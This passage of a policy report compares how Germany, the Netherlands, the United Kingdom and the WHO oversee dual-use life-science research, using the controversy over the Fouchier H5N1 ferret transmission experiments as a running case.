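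Where KEFs did review work on pathogens, they seem to have taken it seriously. In projects involving potentially pandemic organisms, for example, they asked to see risky results again before publication. They also advised some researchers to use a higher biosafety level than the state authority had set, or to avoid creating variants that nobody had described before. The two outright rejections in those years were over military concerns rather than dangerous organisms. One KEF considered an energy project to be arms research, and another objected to Chinese partners known to work for their country's military.

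The government's attention has also shifted towards research security. In 2022 it answered a parliamentary question about dual-use and military research by pointing to existing laws, the KEFs and the joint committee. In early 2024 the research ministry said that these structures should be examined and, if necessary, developed further. It also favoured national guidelines and a central office, with security agencies involved, to help institutions assess sensitive work. By then the main worries were espionage, China and the war in Ukraine. The federal government now describes its approach to international research as "as open as possible, as protected as necessary". This policy does not act on the Council's proposal for a DURC law.

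Germany may still create a new national body. The German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments, has proposed a national platform where scientists and officials would assess risks together and advise institutions. The DFG and Leopoldina guide mentions plans to set it up and says that many KEFs lack the security policy expertise they increasingly need. The platform would mainly address the leakage of knowledge to other states, so it is uncertain how much it would do about dangerous experiments.

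### An H5N1 proposal today

To make H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, a virologist at a German university would have to satisfy strict laws on genetic engineering, infectious diseases and biological agents at work. But these laws mostly deal with accidents, and a permit would not establish whether someone could misuse the results.

Under the model rules of December 2025, the virologist should apply to her university's KEF before she starts this work. If she did not, the KEF could open a case itself after a tip. The chair would make a first assessment within two weeks. The review of a harmless project can end there with a unanimous vote, but this one would almost certainly go to a full review, which should take no more than four weeks. The KEF would discuss the project at a meeting, possibly by video, and would have to let the virologist respond. It could commission outside reports,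 and it could also ask the joint committee for advice if it sent along its own assessment.

The KEF might then approve the project, attach conditions or advise against it. If it told her not to create any variant new to science, as has happened in other cases, she could do little of Fouchier's experiment. It could also suggest that she delay publication or leave out details.

She would be free to ignore all of this. The university's leadership would receive a copy of a negative vote, and the DFG could refuse to fund her work. But Fouchier's money came from the United States, with no Dutch funder involved, and a German virologist with a foreign grant would likewise not need the DFG's money. The remaining legal barrier would be export control, since the EU's dual-use rules cover the transfer of knowledge as well as goods, but it might not apply until she wanted to send her results abroad.

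## How do the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the WHO handle dual-use research?

The Dutch government decided against a national committee for dual-use research in 2015. It relies instead on scientists' own judgement, backed by an advice office and, in rare cases, an export licence. In the United Kingdom, research funders provide the main check on misuse. The WHO has published voluntary guidance for all countries.

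### The Dutch code of conduct

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, or KNAW, wrote a Code of Conduct for Biosecurity in 2007 at the education ministry's request. The code makes researchers, managers, funders and users of research responsible for preventing misuse. It has no legal force and does not specify the government's role.

In *Improving biosecurity* (2013), a KNAW committee examined how well the code had worked. People in the field found its content satisfactory but disagreed about its purpose. Some saw it as a way to raise awareness, others as an alternative to legislation. Senior researchers knew it better than doctoral students. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam was well aware of the risks of its H5N1 work, partly because of the code, but the work still led to an international dispute. A code can make scientists think about misuse, but it can't settle a disagreement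 between scientists who think a paper is worth publishing and officials who fear it will help terrorists.

### An export licence for a paper

In 2012 the Dutch economics ministry told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad for publication. The ministry relied on a European Union regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That regulation exempts basic scientific research, and nobody had applied it to a life-science manuscript before. Erasmus MC, Fouchier's employer, applied for the licence under protest and received it at the end of April.

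Erasmus MC then contested the requirement itself. The trade minister rejected its objection in December 2012, and the District Court of Noord-Holland upheld that decision on 20 September 2013. According to KNAW's summary, the court gave priority to stopping the spread of weapons and so read the exemptions narrowly. It also decided that the ferret experiments were not basic research, because they had the practical purpose of showing that H5N1 could spread through the air. By that reasoning few experiments would count as basic, since most set out to show something. In 2015 an appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

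The same argument could come up again. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept the exemption for basic research, according to *Research Security in Canada and Foreign Jurisdictions*, a survey by the Council of Canadian Academies.

### The committee that the academy proposed

After the dispute, the Dutch state secretary for education and science asked the academy who should assess dual-use research. The state secretary suggested an organisation "similar to the NSABB", but added that it might make decisions or intervene at any stage, from the go-ahead to publication, which the NSABB cannot do.

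The academy first considered existing Dutch bodies. One commission advises the government on licences for genetically modified organisms, and another oversees medical research on people. Both deal with individual projects, and the academy saw useful features in both. But people often disagree about whether a study is dual-use, and rarely about whether it involves human subjects or modified organisms.

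The academy's definition made this harder. Under that definition, a project was dual-use only if it involved an identifiable threat, a significant risk of misuse and possible serious harm. Virologists can't judge such threats without help from security experts. The academy concluded that the country needed a new committee that included both virologists and security experts.

This Biosecurity Advisory Committee for Research in the Life Sciences would have had five to seven permanent members, with outside specialists joining for particular cases. Ministry officials could not have been members. The academy wanted to place the committee within the Health Council, whose independence as an adviser to the government and parliament is set out in law. It decided against hosting the committee itself, because people might think that it put the interests of science first. (The same objection applies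 to the joint committee that Germany's main research funder and national academy run.)

Researchers, institutions and funders could have asked for advice on a proposal, a set of results or a paper. The committee would have advised them to go ahead, to go ahead under certain conditions, or not to do the work or publish it in full. If a researcher still rejected the advice after the committee had reconsidered it, the committee could have approached the head of the institution and finally, with at least two weeks' notice, the government. It would also have handled tips from whistleblowers, followed new developments and published an annual report.

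Nobody would have had to consult this committee or follow its advice. The academy expected that people would seldom, if ever, ignore it. That may be right, but it doesn't address researchers who never consult the committee. Five months later, the German Ethics Council proposed a commission that researchers would have had to consult.

### Why the government said no

The Dutch government replied almost two years later in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), a letter to parliament dated 19 October. The ministers agreed that scientists needed advice early and that fixed lists could not identify all the research that mattered. They also admitted that an export licence was the government's only legal means of preventing publication, and that it applied only at the end of a project.

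But for the time being they saw no added value in a new body. They wanted advice to come from as close to the research as possible, starting with institutions' existing biosafety officers. Researchers could also turn to the government's Biosecurity Office, or to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which knew about dual-use goods from its work on export licences. Nothing suggests that a later government has taken a different view of the committee.

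In Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for 'dangerous' research*, Erik van de Linde of the academy called the decision a great pity. He argued that with one central committee, everyone would know whom to ask, and he doubted that staff at Foreign Affairs were fully up to date on virus mutations. The ministers thought their combination of advisers offered enough expertise and objectivity, and they had been happy with the results of one-off requests for advice. Foreign Affairs received no licence applications for scientific papers in 2014 or 2015, which gave the ministers' view some support but could also mean that authors didn't know they might need a licence.

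The ministers' plan had a more serious weakness. They wrote that early advice might need to be reviewed during a project, because views about biosecurity can change over several years. A researcher could therefore ask at the start, be told there was no problem, and still be required to get a licence at the end. The academy's committee might not have prevented this either, because its advice would not have bound the minister who issues licences.

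Denmark's licensing law was the obvious example of a stricter approach. In *Improving Biosecurity*, a report on a symposium that the academy co-hosted, van 't Hoog (2016) described Denmark and the Netherlands as having different philosophies about regulating dual-use research. The academy had worried that strict national rules could put Dutch scientists at a disadvantage, and it pointed to complaints from Danish researchers.

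### What the Biosecurity Office does

The Biosecurity Office is part of the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM). *Biosecurity op het lab* (Vennis and Bleijs, 2025) describes it as the national information point for the government and for organisations that work with dangerous pathogens. It gives lectures, runs workshops and webinars, and develops web tools.

RIVM lists three tools that institutions and researchers can use to assess themselves. The Biosecurity Self-scan Toolkit uses a few closed questions to give a quick picture of an organisation's strong and weak points. The Vulnerability Scan also looks for weaknesses in an organisation's biosecurity. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) presents the third tool, which is for individual research projects. It helps scientists notice that their work might be open to misuse, but it doesn't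 give them permission to do the work.

Rik Bleijs, who heads the office, said in FHI's *Biosecurity begint bij bewustwording* that spotting risks early and making them manageable was much more important than preventing research. His colleague Iris Vennis added that scientists could, for example, choose a different pathogen or publish sensitive information in another way. This is good advice for most laboratories, but it would have been less useful to Fouchier, whose group already knew the risks and wanted to learn about H5N1 in particular.

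### New Dutch laws

Recent Dutch legislation mostly concerns who gets access to sensitive knowledge. The Government of the Netherlands' *Screening for researchers wising to handle sensitive knowledge* (2025) describes a bill that would make universities and research institutes identify where they work with such knowledge, including in biotechnology. New researchers and master's students, whatever their background, would need screening before handling it. By June 2026 the plan seemed narrower. In the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), the minister promised a law allowing screening, where necessary, of researchers and PhD students from outside the EU.

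The Dutch government also plans to screen investments in biotechnology companies from 2027, according to IO+'s *Stricter rules for Dutch tech investments*. The government's *Interdepartementale Uitvoeringsagenda Biotechnologie 2026* (2026) lists protection against malicious misuse of biotechnology as one of three lines of work on security, but the three goals that follow are about leaks of knowledge, dependence on other countries and investment screening. None involves reviewing experiments. Such laws might stop spies from getting into a flu laboratory, but they would not affect which viruses its scientists make or what they publish.

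### The British funders' policy

Three British funders published joint guidelines on the misuse of research in September 2005 (*Research to be terror checked*, Times Higher Education, 2005). Two were public research councils, the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), and the third was a charity, the Wellcome Trust. Together they spent more than £1.2 billion a year, according to *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities* (Carr, 2006). The NSABB had first met only about ten weeks before the guidelines appeared, so the funders had no record of its work to copy.

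BioWorld reported that they hoped strict self-governance would spare them government regulation. Colin Blakemore, who led the MRC, acknowledged that the measures alone could not deter a committed terrorist.

BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust's *Managing Risks of Research Misuse* (2015) restated the funders' shared approach, but they now have separate policies. BBSRC and MRC belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder. The two councils revised the statement because of advances in engineering biology and artificial intelligence, according to UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*. The current version, UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, dates from June 2026 and covers everything UKRI funds, in any country.

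The policy covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Its examples include changing which species a pathogen can infect, modelling how it spreads through the air, collecting unknown microbes from wild animals, and using AI to redesign the genes that make a microbe dangerous.

Scientists must first look for a safer way to answer their question, such as using a virus that can only multiply in the laboratory. They must also show that the expected benefits significantly outweigh the risks. Applicants then describe any risk of misuse in their grant application, and reviewers consider whether the work is justified and whether the applicant has thought enough about alternatives. UKRI makes the final decision. It can ask for more expert advice, require a formal risk assessment, or make funding conditional on approval by a local safety committee.

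Once the work has begun, grant holders must tell UKRI about any significant new risk. If an organism unexpectedly becomes more dangerous, they must consider asking the relevant authority to approve the work again. In Israel, they would have to stop the work first. UKRI does not check papers before publication, but expects scientists to consider national security before they share results.

This system can be criticised for depending on applicants to report the risks of their own work. UKRI promises that declaring a risk will not count against an application, which removes one reason to hide it. Reviewers can also raise risks that the applicant missed, but UKRI does not require a security expert to see every risky proposal.

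The policy also contains two standards that can conflict. It requires benefits to significantly outweigh risks, but also says UKRI will fund research that has suitable safeguards and responsible oversight. An experiment in a well-run laboratory could meet the second standard but fail the first because of the risks of publishing its results.

### British law and the national strategies

Other rules apply whoever pays for the research. UKRI lists the main ones:

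- Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 controls which sites can obtain, store and work with certain pathogens and toxins.
- The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require scientists to assess the risks of their work, notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, about certain pathogens, and use a suitably secure laboratory.
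- The Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008 makes it illegal to hold certain animal pathogens without a licence, which HSE issues.
- The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 make employers protect their workers from dangerous organisms.
- The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans anyone from developing or keeping biological agents that have no peaceful justification.

Apart from the first and last, these laws are mainly about accidents and the spread of disease. None requires anyone to ask whether a published method would help an attacker.

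Neither of the UK government's two biological security strategies created a national board to review experiments. Nelson said in evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in 2019 that the 2018 Biological Security Strategy was the first policy paper to set out a single approach to biological risks for the whole government. The 2023 strategy committed the government to creating a Biosecurity Leadership Council to bring officials together with scientists and companies.

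No such board seems to have appeared since. UKRI's 2026 statement lists the laws, guidance and official bodies that researchers should know about, and the closest thing to a board on the list is a network in which regulators of engineering biology share advice. UKRI would surely have told applicants about a board they had to consult, but it might not have mentioned one that ministers were still planning.

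### An H5N1 proposal in both countries

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who would see the proposal first | The institution's biosafety officer | The institution's safety committee, then UKRI's reviewers if it applied there for money |
| Who could stop the work on safety grounds | The ministry that licenses genetically modified organisms | HSE |
| Who could stop the work because of possible misuse | The institution, or a Dutch funder by refusing to pay | The institution, or UKRI by refusing to pay |
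| Who could stop the paper | The minister responsible for export licences | No dedicated reviewer, though export controls might apply |

The British system is more likely to catch the problem early, because UKRI's examples include changing a pathogen's host range. A reviewer would have to ask whether a safer method could answer the research question. A virus that multiplies only in the laboratory might show how H5N1 enters cells, but it can't show whether H5N1 spreads between ferrets. UKRI would then have to decide whether the remaining work was worth the risk.

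As in Germany, a scientist with a foreign grant like Fouchier's would avoid this check. The scientist would still need to satisfy HSE, but HSE would mainly look at whether the virus could escape.

### The WHO's guidance

The WHO has no power to approve or stop an experiment. In 2012 it could only bring experts together to discuss the H5N1 papers. Its main contribution since then has been the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, a non-binding document published in 2022. The framework sets out nine values and principles, a six-step method for managing risks, and checklists for different groups.

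According to the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research*, released on 5 February 2026, governments should draw on the document when they write laws, regulations and guidelines, pay for training, and update their plans as science changes. Research institutions can use it for advice on assessing risks and setting up their own boards to review dual-use research. The WHO does not tell governments to create a national board like the NSABB.

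The framework includes a checklist for journal editors who receive a worrying paper. The WHO notes that many journals already make such checks voluntarily but inconsistently, and that no international standard exists for weighing a paper's benefits against its risks. The WHO also considers the framework's tools equally suitable for biodefence laboratories, which Israel's law does not cover.

The WHO has a technical advisory group on dual-use research, which helped to write the February document. The group is the WHO's closest equivalent to the NSABB, since it gives advice and has no authority over laboratories. The organisation also offers an online course and is preparing a tool to help countries evaluate how they manage biological risks.

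It is hard to tell how much difference the framework has made. *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, a page from the WHO's regional office for Africa, covers a pilot in Uganda but gives no results.

A voluntary framework is likely to do least in countries where governments are least interested, but a binding system would probably never come into existence. In its 2013 report, KNAW examined an American proposal for an international authority to oversee the most dangerous research. It doubted that countries could agree on one, since they had not even agreed on inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons. It also pointed out that only a few countries had the institutions such a system would need.

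Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* is the clearest sign that the WHO framework is being adopted. It requires the organisations Wellcome funds to follow the framework, although it takes local conditions into account. They must also put a person or committee in charge of biological risks throughout a project, and Wellcome will pay for staff to do this if the institution has none. In a country without its own rules on dual-use research, a Wellcome grant could make the WHO's voluntary guidance compulsory for a laboratory.
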